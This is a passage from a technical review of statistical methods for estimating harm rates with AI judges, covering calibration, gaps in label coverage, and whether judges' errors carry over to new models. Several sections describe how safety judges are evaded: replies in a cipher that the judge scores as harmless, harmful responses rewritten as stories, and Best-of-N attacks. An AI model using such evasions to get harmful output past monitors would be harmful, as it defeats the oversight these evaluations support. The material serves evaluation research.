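- The weights that would make the labelled set match the pool are themselves a combination of the chosen functions.

Li gives the first three. The fourth follows because the curve's errors in the labelled set are uncorrelated with every function in the regression, and so with any combination of them. This fourth condition is a form of the double robustness described earlier, and Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta show that regression estimates have this property even when the analyst never models the weights. The two rates can also agree by luck if the curve's errors cancel over the pool.

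### How precise the estimate is

Li's 95% confidence interval is θ̂ ± 1.96√V. With n outputs in the pool and Ŷ for the curve's predictions, the variance estimate for the judge version is

V = (1/m²) × Σ kᵢ²(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)² + (1/n²) × Σ (Ŷⱼ − θ̂)².

The first sum, over the labelled outputs, measures the uncertainty in the fitted curve, and the second, over the pool, measures the uncertainty from sampling the pool. In the example with 1,000 labels, the second term adds less than 1% to the variance. For curves with more functions, kᵢ is aᵀM⁻¹ψ(Sᵢ), where a is the average of ψ(S) over the pool and M is the average of ψ(S)ψ(S)ᵀ over the labelled set.

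Theorem 1 states when this interval has the right coverage for the projected effect in large samples. The main conditions are that:

- the trusted dataset becomes negligibly small relative to the large one as both grow;
- the observations are independent;
- the error in the estimated apparent effect shrinks faster than 1/√m.

The last condition is often plausible when the large dataset is big enough. The crop data have 611 experimental comparisons and about 1.31 million satellite yield estimates. Since 611 is less than the square root of 1.31 million, the error in the apparent effect only needs to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4, a common requirement for statistical methods that use machine learning.

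For judges, the last condition holds automatically because the scores are known. The first condition matters less. If the labelled outputs are separate from the pool, the two remaining errors are independent and V includes both, so the labelled set can be any size relative to the pool. The conditions don't include overlap, because the curve can make a prediction for any score.

Independence is the condition that evaluators are most likely to violate. Experiments at the same site or in the same year tend to have similar results, and Li acknowledges that the method ignores this. Judge evaluations have the same problem when many outputs come from one prompt template or one red-teamer. Four hundred labels on outputs from 20 prompts may contain much less information than 400 labels on unrelated outputs, which would make the interval too narrow.

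Li's Theorem 2 shows that as the trusted share of the data approaches zero, the estimator's variance approaches the lowest that any well-behaved estimator of the projected effect can achieve without further assumptions. The corresponding minimum for the true effect depends on how rare each kind of case is in the trusted dataset, and it can be infinite when overlap is weak. The minimum for the projected effect doesn't grow in this way. Much of the method's stability therefore comes from estimating the projected effect instead of the true effect, which is harder to estimate.

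### Results from simulations and crop data

Li compared the method with a doubly robust weighted estimator in simulations with 100 trusted observations and 10,000 biased ones. The first set of simulations, adapted from one by Kallus and colleagues, has one feature, whose distribution in the trusted dataset moves progressively further from the target distribution. The second set has ten features and includes cases where the straight line has the wrong form. The table gives each method's coverage of its own target.

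| Simulation | True effect | Projected effect | Li's coverage of projected effect | Weighted estimator's coverage of true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, no shift | 1.75 | 1.75 | 93% | 90% |
| One feature, largest shift | 1.75 | 1.39 | 92% | 33% |
| Ten features, right form | 0.68 | 0.68 | 95% | 82–92% |
| Ten features, wrong form | 1.18 | 1.79 | 91–93% | 70–88% |

The effects in the first two rows follow from the simulation's formulas. The 92% and 33% are not directly comparable because the two methods are estimating different numbers. Li does not report how often the new intervals contained the true effect, but their average width at the largest shift, about 1, suggests that they would have contained it roughly 70% of the time. That would still be much better than 33%, partly because the weighted estimator's intervals were only half as wide.

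The last row is less favourable. Li's intervals were about 0.6 wide and centred near 1.79, so they would almost never have contained the true effect of 1.18, while the weighted estimator's intervals contained it at least 70% of the time. Part of the effect in these simulations depended on features in a way that the biased data barely reflected. The calibration could not adjust for that part, so the projected effect stayed close to the trial's own average of about 1.8. Similarly, if a judge's scores were unrelated to one kind of harm, calibrating them would leave the estimated rate of that harm close to its rate in the labelled set.

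For the crop data, Li repeatedly drew a random 10% of both datasets and calculated each estimate 100 times.

| | Weighted estimator | More stable weighted estimator | Li's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimates | 415,000 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Average interval width (tonnes per hectare) | 269 | 1.49 | 0.99 |
| Coverage | 98% | 93% | 96% |

The ordinary weighted estimator was useless here because the experimental sites cover the region so unevenly that some weights became enormous. The second estimator, which other researchers designed to need less overlap, was far better, but its variance was still about six times that of Li's method.

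These results show that the method is stable, but they are weaker evidence that it is accurate. Nobody knows the true average effect of rotation over the region, so Li used the estimates from the full data as the true values, 0.905 tonnes per hectare for the weighted estimators and 0.906 for the new method. Kluger and colleagues, whose regression allowed for differences between sites and years, estimated an average benefit of 1.02 tonnes. Their test on left-out sites is better evidence that the calibration works in new places, although it covers only places where someone had run an experiment.

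### Calibrating real judges

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tests a similar approach on language models. Landesberg and Narayan compared five systems on the same 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano judged every answer, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the cost, supplied the trusted scores. Both graded quality rather than harm.

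Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression instead of a straight line. This method fits the curve that comes closest to the trusted scores without ever falling as the judge's score rises. It starts with the average trusted score at each judge score. Wherever a higher judge score has a lower average, it merges the two groups and gives both their combined average. For example, if equal numbers of answers have judge scores of 0.6 and 0.7, with trusted averages of 0.30 and 0.20, the curve gives 0.25 to both. Merging keeps the overall average of the labelled set unchanged. In the three-bin example, the probability of harm already rises with the score, so this method would converge on the true 20%.

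A second version combines the judge's score with the answer's length, because judges often give long answers higher scores regardless of quality. It then fits a rising curve to the combined measure.

Calibration reduced the typical error in a system's average score from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. It improved the rankings less. The version that included length ordered 94% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 91% for the raw judge scores.

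Confidence intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained the true average only 15–52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to 93–99% with two changes. They refitted the curve on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, keeping all the answers to a prompt together, and they added the curve's average error on labelled answers it had not been fitted to. The second change is the correction used in random audits.

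The cheapest successful design used GPT-5 to score 5% of about 5,000 answers from one system, then applied the resulting curve to all five systems. It ordered 99% of pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. The saving shrank when GPT-5 scored a larger share of the answers. These figures exclude the cost of checking that the curve works for each system, which Landesberg and Narayan estimate adds 10–20% at first. GPT-5's scores cost about a fifth of a cent each, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to the cost of an evaluation with human experts.

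### Why reusing old answers failed

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the other systems without generating new answers. They took the base system's answers and weighted each one by the probability that the other system would write it, divided by the probability that the base system would. This is another form of reweighting, applied to complete texts instead of a few recorded features.

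Reweighting the base system's answers performed worse than guessing, with the raw weights putting only 38% of pairs in the right order. For the three systems that differed from the base, the weighted answers carried as much information as an equally weighted sample less than 1% of the size. Smoothing the weights raised that share above 80%, but still put only 47% of pairs in the right order. Smoothing could not supply the kinds of answers that the base system rarely wrote. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that only 19–49% of the base system's answers were typical of the system under evaluation, and they recommend at least 70% before relying on this method.

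Errors in the probabilities themselves added to the problem. For the copy of the base system, every answer should have had the same weight, but the weighted sample was worth only 26% of its actual size. A doubly robust estimator that combined the weights with the calibration curve ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, no better than the 94.4% from the curve alone. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend generating new answers from each system and calibrating the judge's scores on them, which is usually cheap compared with getting trusted labels.

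### Testing whether the curve still applies

A flexible curve solves the problem of shape, but calibration still relies on a given score meaning the same thing in the labelled set and the pool. Landesberg and Narayan tested this assumption in a separate experiment with 9,999 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which people preferred answer A about half the time. When the labelled set had the same balance, calibration had a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the Rogan–Gladen correction with the best threshold. When they changed the labelled set so that A won only 30% of the comparisons, the calibrated estimate was 14 points too low, and when A won 70%, it was 14 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points throughout.

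To catch such failures, Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing each new system with 50 to 200 trusted labels. The evaluator calculates the average of Y − f(S, X), where f is the fitted curve, and tests whether it differs from zero. In the main experiment, the copy, the larger model and the system with a new prompt all passed. The deliberately unhelpful system failed clearly because the curve overestimated its average quality by 0.31, though it still ranked last. In another experiment, on programming problems, the audit showed that calibrated scores were 0.065 too high when GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers.

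When a system fails the audit, Landesberg and Narayan advise refitting the curve with labels from that system or declining to report its average score. The evaluator could also add the average error from the audit to the estimate, but that would correct only the overall average, not the scores of particular groups of answers.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence when harm is rare. If a curve predicts a 1% harm rate for a new model and the true rate is 2%, an audit of 200 random outputs should find about four harmful ones instead of the predicted two. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the curve would usually pass even though the true rate is twice the prediction.

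## What is being estimated when the labelled set does not cover the pool

A fitted calibration curve gives a probability of harm for every possible score, including scores that no labelled output has. Harrison Li shows that the pool average of the best-fitting curve, the projected harm rate, is well defined and has a valid confidence interval even when overlap fails. Ameur and colleagues prove that when the labels miss part of the pool, the data do not determine the true harm rate without further assumptions. Both results are correct because the projected harm rate and the true harm rate are different quantities.

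### One labelled set, three possible harm rates

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 outputs. Half had a judge score of 0.1, and 2% of those were harmful. The other half had a score of 0.3, and 10% of those were harmful. In the pool, 50% of outputs score 0.1, 30% score 0.3 and 20% score 0.9. Nobody has labelled an output that scored 0.9.

The straight line through the two known points is −0.02 + 0.4 × S, which predicts 34% harm at a score of 0.9. The estimated harm rate is therefore 0.50 × 2% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.20 × 34% = 10.8%, and Li's formula gives a 95% interval from 7.9% to 13.7%. The true rate depends on the actual harm rate at a score of 0.9.

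| True harm at score 0.9 | True harm rate of the pool | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 10.8% | 7.9% to 13.7% |
| 34% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 7.9% to 13.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 10.8% | 7.9% to 13.7% |

The labelled data are the same in all three rows, so the estimate and the interval are also the same. If the evaluator repeated the labelling many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the projected harm rate, 10.8%, whatever the harm rate among outputs scored 0.9. But the interval in the table contains the true rate only if between about 20% and 49% of the outputs scored 0.9 are harmful. With 4,000 labels at the same two scores, the interval would narrow to between 9.4% and 12.2%, and it would still not contain the true rate in the top and bottom rows.

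If the evaluator assumes nothing about the outputs that score 0.9, the harm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. The other outputs contribute 4 percentage points (0.50 × 2% + 0.30 × 10%), and the outputs that score 0.9, the fifth of the pool that the labels don't cover, add between 0 and 20.

Li accepts this, writing that without overlap the average effect in the target population is no longer identified, so even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it. He proposes the projected effect as a replacement. When overlap holds, the projected effect can be read as a weighted average of the true effects, but that interpretation may not hold here. The estimate of 10.8% equals 1.1 × 10% − 0.1 × 2%, which puts a negative weight on the low-scoring outputs. If harm at 0.9 is 10%, no mixture of the pool's outputs has a harm rate as high as 10.8%.

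Both of Li's simulations keep overlap, so they do not test this situation. In the original version of the one-feature simulation, about a third of the target population had feature values that never occurred in the trial. Li changed the trial's distribution to restore overlap because the competing estimators would otherwise have failed.

The estimate also depends heavily on the type of curve. A logistic curve through the same two points predicts 95% harm at a score of 0.9, which gives an estimated harm rate of 22.9%. An isotonic curve that stays flat beyond the labelled scores predicts 10% at that score, which gives an estimate of 6%. All three curves fit the labelled data perfectly, so a test of fit cannot distinguish between them.

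### Covering every score is not covering every kind of output

Labelling some outputs at every score would solve the problem in the example above, but it would not guarantee overlap, because outputs with the same score can differ in ways that are related to harm.

Suppose the labelled set covers all three scores, with harm rates of 2%, 10% and 80%. Reweighting by score then gives an overall harm rate of 20%. Now suppose 5% of the pool is replies to a new attack in which users ask for the answer in a cipher. The judge cannot read the cipher, so it gives these replies a score of 0.1, but half of them are harmful. The pool's true harm rate is 22.4%. Comparing scores between the labelled set and the pool would not reveal the problem, because the labelled set contains plenty of outputs that score 0.1.

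If the evaluator has recorded which outputs are in cipher, they can see that the labelled set has none and report that the harm rate is between 19.9% and 24.9%. If nobody has recorded this, the same gap becomes a failure of exchangeability that the evaluator cannot see, so they have no reason to report a range. In both cases, Li's curve gives the enciphered replies the same 2% as other low-scoring outputs, because it depends only on the score.

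*Conditional Cross-Design Synthesis Estimators for Generalizability in Medicaid* (Degtiar, Layton and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for gaps in coverage when there are many recorded features. To apply it to judge evaluation, the evaluator would fit a model that predicts whether an output came from the labelled set or the pool. An output counts as covered if both datasets have enough outputs with a similar predicted probability. The evaluator has to choose what "enough" and "similar" mean, and the check can find gaps only in the recorded features.

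The labelled set can also lack some kinds of output purely by chance. If it could have included Vietnamese outputs but happens to have none, more labelling from the same source will eventually supply some. More labelling won't supply any if the source is a red team that worked only in English.

### What each response assumes

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle a gap. The table applies them to the example with no labels at 0.9 and shows what each assumes about the uncovered fifth of the pool.

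| Response | Assumed harm at score 0.9 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the straight line | 34% | 10.8% |
| Extend a logistic curve | 95% | 22.9% |
| Subtract the judge's average error at other scores | 76% | 19.2% |
| Use an older audit that found 60–90% | 60–90% | 16% to 22% |
| Merge scores of 0.3 and 0.9 | 10% | 6% |
| Leave these outputs out | None | 5%, for the other four fifths |
| Assume only that harm does not fall as the score rises | 10–100% | 6% to 24% |
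| Assume nothing | 0–100% | 4% to 24% |

### Extending the curve

Extending the curve relies on the strong assumption that it keeps its shape where there are no labels. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, write the prediction for an uncovered group as the fitted curve plus a correction. Extrapolating is then the same as assuming, with complete certainty, that the correction is zero. They argue that an analyst who considers outside knowledge too weak to inform the correction has no better grounds for setting it to zero.

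One test of extrapolation used simulated trials of HIV treatment that admitted only patients with at most 300 CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) per cubic millimetre of blood. It estimated the treatment's average effect on later CD4 counts in a population where about half the patients started with more than 300. When the effect kept growing in a straight line above 300, the 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. When the effect levelled off above 300, the estimates were 22% too high on average, and the intervals contained the true average effect only 7% of the time.

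These figures are for trials of 1,000 patients. With 500 patients, coverage in the second scenario rose to 25%, but only because the intervals were wider. Larger trials estimated the same wrong number more precisely, and extra labels at scores of 0.1 and 0.3 would do the same in the example.

### Borrowing the bias from the region of overlap

The judge's scores for the uncovered outputs are evidence about them. *Cross-design synthesis* uses this kind of evidence. Like the method of Kallus and colleagues, it corrects predictions from a large, biased dataset with a small trusted one. The analyst measures the bias as a function of the recorded features where the two datasets overlap, then subtracts the same bias from the predictions in the region the trusted data do not cover.

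The key assumption, which Degtiar and colleagues call constant conditional bias, is that cases with the same recorded features have the same average bias inside and outside the region of overlap. For example, an evaluator who has found that a judge's scores are on average 10 points too high on high-scoring English outputs about chemistry might assume that they are also 10 points too high on high-scoring Vietnamese outputs on the same subject.

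This assumption cannot be tested with the data, and it fails if an unrecorded factor affects both the bias and which cases the trusted dataset includes. This could easily happen in judge evaluation. Experts may leave out outputs because they are very long, in a cipher or in an unfamiliar language, and the judge may make more mistakes on them for the same reasons.

The method also needs a rule for how the bias varies. In the example, the scores of 0.1 and 0.3 are 8 and 20 points higher than the true percentages of harm. If the evaluator subtracts the average error, 14 points, from a score of 0.9, the predicted harm is 76% and the estimated harm rate is 19.2%. If the evaluator instead assumes that the error keeps growing in a straight line, it reaches 56 points at 0.9 and the predicted harm is 34%, the same result as extending the calibration line. Borrowing the bias therefore adds information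 only when features other than the score link the uncovered outputs to labelled ones.

Degtiar and colleagues developed the method to study Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They wanted to know how each of ten health plans in New York City would affect health spending if everyone in the city's programme enrolled in it. Beneficiaries there who do not choose a plan get one at random, but they make up only 7% of the programme and differ from the rest. Some of those who chose a plan resemble nobody in the randomized group.

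About 60% of the sample fell in the region of overlap. A doubly robust version of cross-design synthesis gave estimates of log spending 12.5% to 16.7% higher than a regression that extrapolated from the randomized group, and for eight of the ten plans the two confidence intervals did not overlap. Each method relied on its own untestable assumption, and nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth.

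In simulations, when the researchers took the outcomes of people who had chosen their own treatment at face value, the 95% intervals never contained the true value. Intervals from cross-design synthesis reached 95% coverage, except for a weighting version with a badly wrong model. When the assumption of constant bias was violated, both synthesis and extrapolation became more biased, but synthesis generally did better.

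### Adding outside knowledge

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, propose estimating the covered part from data and the uncovered part from outside knowledge. For a harm rate, the formula is

θ = (covered share) × (harm rate among covered outputs) + (uncovered share) × (harm rate among uncovered outputs).

The labelled set supplies the harm rate among covered outputs, and a *simulation model* supplies the rate among uncovered outputs. The simulation model can be anything from a range of plausible values to a detailed model of how the outcome comes about. In the example, if an older audit had found that 60% to 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 were harmful, the pool's harm rate would be between 4% + 0.2 × 60% = 16% and 4% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%.

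If the evaluator can say which values are more likely for the uncovered part, they can use a distribution instead of a range. They repeatedly draw a value for the uncovered part from that distribution, a value for the covered part from its estimated sampling distribution, and a fresh sample from the pool. The middle 95% of the results form an interval that reflects both sampling error and uncertainty about the uncovered part.

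Zivich and colleagues tried this on a trial that compared two text messages, one offering a home testing kit for sexually transmitted infections and the other directing people to a walk-in clinic. They removed all the women from the trial data, estimated the effect for a hypothetical clinic where 57% of patients were women, and checked the results against the complete trial. The kits increased testing more among men than among women, so methods that applied the men's results to women overestimated the effect. With accurate outside knowledge about women, the synthesis estimate nearly matched the one from the complete trial.

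They also ran 2,000 simulated trials of 1,000 people each. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true effect.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Report the effect for men as if it applied to everyone | 4–27% |
| Ignore gender in the analysis | 4–26% |
| Add accurate outside knowledge | 95–98% |
| Add a wide range centred on no difference between men and women | 100% |
| Add outside knowledge with the difference in the wrong direction | 0–2% |

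The good results come from an ideal case, because the outside knowledge in most of those simulations came from a second, hidden trial of 2,000 or 4,000 people in the target population, including women. An evaluator with that many labels from the pool would hardly need the original labelled set. When little is known, the wide range is a more realistic choice. In the regression version, it gave intervals almost four times as wide as those that ignored gender, but they always contained the true value.

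Zivich and colleagues also applied the method to real HIV data. They had a trial of 276 women and wanted to estimate the effect of taking two drugs instead of one among the 1,932 women with HIV in a study. About 71% of the women in that study had CD4 counts within the trial's range, 20% had lower counts and 9% had higher ones. They assumed that adding the second drug would change a woman's later CD4 count by −20 to +150 cells if she was below the range, and by −20 to +100 if she was above it.

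The resulting estimate was a gain of 50 to 94 cells, or 23 to 120 after allowing for sampling error. Extrapolating the trial's results gave a gain of 51 cells, with an interval from −47 to 150. The bounds were more informative because the researchers ruled out large harms that the extrapolated curve allowed. They based that judgment on drug studies from the period, which readers can examine and dispute.

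### Merging features

A gap may exist only because the evaluator has divided the outputs too finely. Suppose the labelled set has high-scoring outputs in English and low-scoring outputs in Vietnamese, but no high-scoring outputs in Vietnamese. Grouping outputs by score alone closes the gap, but this is safe only if high-scoring outputs have the same harm rate in both languages.

In *Feasible Fusion*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study when merging datasets can work. They look at ride-hailing, where a company's rules may forbid certain prices or dispatch decisions in certain situations. The company's records then lack those combinations, however many trips it logs, although a randomized experiment may include them. This gap is in the large dataset, whereas in judge evaluation it is in the small trusted one, so their results apply here only by analogy.

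Du and colleagues call a gap *recoverable* if every action appears somewhere in the company's records but some combinations of action and situation do not. Merging similar situations can then restore overlap. A gap is *irreducible* if an action never appears in the records. They prove that the mismatch between the datasets is then at least the share of the experiment that used the missing actions, however situations are merged.

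The missing Vietnamese outputs are similar to a recoverable gap, because the labelled set includes other Vietnamese outputs and outputs in other languages with the same score. An attack style that is absent from the labelled set is closer to an irreducible gap. The evaluator can still merge it with other attacks, but this assumes that it succeeds as often as they do, which may be what the evaluation is meant to measure.

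Merging also discards information. Du and colleagues show that restoring overlap competes with keeping the information that predicts the outcome. In the example, combining the scores of 0.3 and 0.9 into a single "0.3 or above" group restores overlap completely, because every pool output now belongs to a group with labels. The estimate is then 6%. If 80% of the outputs at 0.9 are harmful, the true rate is 20%, but checking the merged groups for overlap would not reveal the error.

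To limit this loss, Du and colleagues train a neural network to predict outcomes and learn which situations to merge at the same time. In synthetic tests, the network's accuracy stayed nearly steady as the overlap shrank, while other methods became much less accurate. An evaluator with a few hundred labels could not train such a network reliably and would have to choose by hand which features to merge.

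### Restricting the question

The evaluator can also report a harm rate for only the outputs that the labelled set covers. In the example, 5% of the outputs that score 0.1 or 0.3 are harmful, with a 95% interval from about 3.7% to 6.3%. This needs no assumption about the outputs that score 0.9, but it excludes them, even though the judge scored them as the most dangerous.

Zivich and colleagues object that restricting the question still leaves a need for answers about the group left out. A clinic that learned only about men would still have to decide what to offer women. Similarly, a developer who releases a model also releases the uncovered fifth of its behaviour. Readers may also mistake the restricted figure for the full one. In the HIV simulations with 1,000 trial patients, the intervals for the covered patients were the narrowest of any method, but they never contained the average effect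 for the whole population.

### Reporting a range

If no assumption about the gap seems safe, the evaluator can report the full range of harm rates that the data allow. Ameur and colleagues give the general rule that the harm rate is between ν and ν + ρ, where ν is what the covered outputs contribute to the harm rate and ρ is the share of the pool that is uncovered. In the example, ν is 4% and ρ is 20%, so the harm rate is between 4% and 24%. Further assumptions can narrow the range. If harm does not become less likely as the score rises, at least 10% of the outputs at 0.9 are harmful, so the harm rate is at least 6%.

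The range can show that an extrapolation is wrong. In one example from Ameur and colleagues, the labels did not cover a fifth of an AI agent's trajectories, so its success rate had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%. Extrapolating from short trajectories gave 43.1%, which is below the lowest possible rate. The true rate was 52.5%.

Ranges become too wide to use when the evaluator records many features. In a simulation with 48 groups of trajectories, many groups had too few labels for the correction. The table shows how much of the target the remaining groups covered. The third column gives the width of the range if the analyst does not guess about the groups with too few labels. The last column gives the average error if the analyst guesses by applying the judge's overall error rates to those groups.

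| Labels | Share of target covered | Width of range | Average error with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 79 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 58 points | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 36 points | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80% | 20 points | 7.7 points |

A calibration curve would need fewer labels, because a group with only harmless examples still gives an estimate of its harm rate.

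A wide range can still be enough for a decision. If a model's harm rate is between 4% and 24%, it passes a limit of 25% and fails a limit of 3%, whatever the harm rate is at 0.9. The range leaves the decision open only if the developer's limit falls between 4% and 24%.

The same logic applies to comparisons between models. A model with a range of 4% to 24% is certainly worse than one with a range of 1% to 3%, but the data don't show whether it is worse than one with a range of 6% to 10%. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting only the orderings that hold for every value in the ranges. In 1,000 simulations, this approach never excluded a system's true rank, whereas ranking them by the midpoints of their ranges gave the wrong order every time.

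### Labelling a few outputs from the gap

If experts can read the uncovered outputs, labelling a small random sample of those outputs is more useful than making any of these assumptions. Suppose experts label 30 outputs drawn at random from those that score 0.9. The standard error of the harmful share in that sample is at most 9 percentage points. Outputs that score 0.9 are a fifth of the pool, so they add at most 1.8 points to the standard error of the overall harm rate, or roughly plus or minus 4 points at 95% confidence. Without the new labels, the uncovered outputs left a range 20 points wide for the overall rate.

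The table shows typical results for the three possibilities from the start of the example. The intervals use exact binomial limits for the 30 labels and leave out the uncertainty about the covered outputs, which is about 1 point either way.

| True harm at score 0.9 | Harmful outputs among 30 | 95% interval for the pool's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 4.4% to 9.3% |
| 34% | 10 | 7.5% to 14.6% |
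| 80% | 24 | 16.3% to 22.5% |

Thirty labels from the uncovered fifth of the pool clearly separate the worst case from the other two, which 3,000 more labels at scores of 0.1 and 0.3 could not do. They separate the two milder cases less clearly, and they are too few for a strict limit. Even if none of the 30 were harmful, the uncovered fifth could still raise the harm rate by up to about 2 percentage points.

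The evaluator can choose replies from a gap to label only if they know where the gap is. If 5% of the replies are in cipher and nobody has recorded which ones, the evaluator has to sample from the whole pool, and 30 random labels would include only one or two cipher replies. Setting aside part of the labelling budget for a random sample of the whole pool, in addition to labelling the known gaps, gives the evaluator some chance of finding a group that nobody has recorded.

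## Whether a judge's errors carry over to new models, attacks and tasks

An evaluator who cannot label a random sample of the pool has to assume that either the judge's error rates or its calibration curve stays the same when the model, the attack or the task changes. Several researchers have measured how judges' errors change, but few had human labels for harm. The larger studies use labels for whether an AI agent completed its task.

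### The same outputs in a different style

The simplest test changes how an output reads without changing whether it is harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model responses from JailbreakBench, a public safety benchmark. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority label was "harmful" for half of them. A language model rewrote each response in three styles, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the old ones for at least 99% of the responses in each style. Four open safety judges then graded all the versions.

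The lists made little difference, but the stories changed the judges' error rates a great deal.

| Judge | Missed harm: original | Missed harm: story | False flags: original | False flags: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three judges became more lenient and one became stricter, so no single adjustment for stories would work for all of them. With only 50 responses of each kind, each response accounts for 2 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be chance.

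The largest change is the 24-point rise in missed harm for the HarmBench classifier, but the changes in false flags distort the estimate more when harm is rare. Suppose an evaluator measures LLaMA Guard's error rates on the original responses and then uses it on a pool of stories with 1% harm. With the error rates in the table, it would flag 18.8% of the pool, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an estimated harm rate of 8.1%. The same calculation for the HarmBench classifier gives −11%.

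Deliberate attempts to fool a judge can be far more effective than these stories, which weren't written for that purpose. Eiras and colleagues found that some attempts led a judge to pass every harmful response.

### New attacks and new target models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges under conditions closer to real red-teaming. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automated searches with thousands of attempts. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. Four judges graded the same responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier.

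The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on 2,746 responses, chosen so that half were harmful for each pairing of attack and model. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, and their accuracy varied by pairing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. With about 137 responses per pairing on average, that gap is roughly twice its standard error. Accuracy also varied with the content of the request, averaging 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge.

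These figures don't show how often the judges are wrong across a whole pool, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Suppose two judges always agree, and both have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If people label only responses that the first judge flags, the second will flag all of them too. If half of those responses are harmful, the second judge will be right on only half of them, despite its low error rates across the whole pool. Accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that the four judges tend to make StrongREJECT's mistakes. The four did share mistakes with each other. On responses that three of them all got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, so agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right.

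The share of a judge's flags that are correct can differ between attacks. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which samples many responses and looks for one that a judge flags, had the highest success rate according to the judge. After the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct, Best-of-N had the lowest. An evaluator who used another attack's share to adjust the Best-of-N result would have overestimated its success rate.

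A judge's calibration curve can change from one attack to another even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most of them fail, so a large share of the judge's flags will be false. A judge with 95% specificity has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmless responses. The results are therefore evidence against carrying a calibration curve from one attack to another, but they don't show whether the error rates also changed. The differences in accuracy between pairings suggest that they did, though only among responses that StrongREJECT had flagged.

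Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared two judges on a much larger scale but without human labels. The HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT both graded 5,269,564 responses from 25 models under 10 attacks. StrongREJECT consistently rated fewer attacks successful, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap varied, reaching 25% for specific attacks and 24% across models.

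When two judges disagree about a response, at least one of them must disagree with the human standard. But the gap between the shares of responses they flag can change even if both judges' error rates stay the same. Suppose one judge falsely flags 5% of harmless responses and has a Youden index of 0.85, while the other falsely flags 2% and has an index of 0.60. With those figures fixed, the first judge's flagged rate will be 3 points higher than the second's when no responses are harmful and 23 points higher when 80% are.

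A much smaller comparison in the same paper is better evidence that a judge's errors change between models, because it includes human grades. Beyer and colleagues re-examined published results for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The automated judge had rated about 12.5% of o1's responses and 21.1% of Claude's as unsafe, while human graders rated 8% and 10% as unsafe. Except by chance, a judge with the same error rates on both models can't widen the difference between them, but this one widened it from 2 points to almost 9. It overcounted unsafe responses by about 14 for o1 and 35 for Claude. If the people and the judge graded the same responses, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The automated figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart.

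They recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence should check about 100 of the judge's grades by hand. That would catch a large change in the judge's errors, but it would often miss a fall in specificity from 95% to 93%, which is enough to triple the Rogan–Gladen estimate when the true harm rate is 1%.

### New versions of a coding agent

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* measures what happens when developers estimate a judge's error rates on one version of an agent and reuse them for the next. Jiapeng Li collected patches that 35 public coding agents had written for the same 250 software issues. The agents all used the same simple framework, mini-SWE-agent, mostly with different language models. A patch counted as successful if it passed the software's tests. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, read each issue and patch and decided whether the patch solved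 the issue. All three graded 8,743 patches.

Jiapeng Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer agents before collecting verdicts from three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. The difference in success rate between two versions, as estimated from the raw verdicts, was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's rate with error rates from the older one raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of cases, the corrected success rate was below zero or above 100%.

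Part of this increase would have happened even with constant error rates, because the judges' median Youden indices were only 0.19 to 0.38, so low that the correction magnified sampling noise. To measure that part, Jiapeng Li simulated judges whose errors depended on the issue and the true label but not on the agent. The correction multiplied the average error by 1.7 for the simulated judges and by 5.2 for the real ones, more than in any of the 200 simulations. The judges' error rates must therefore have changed between versions.

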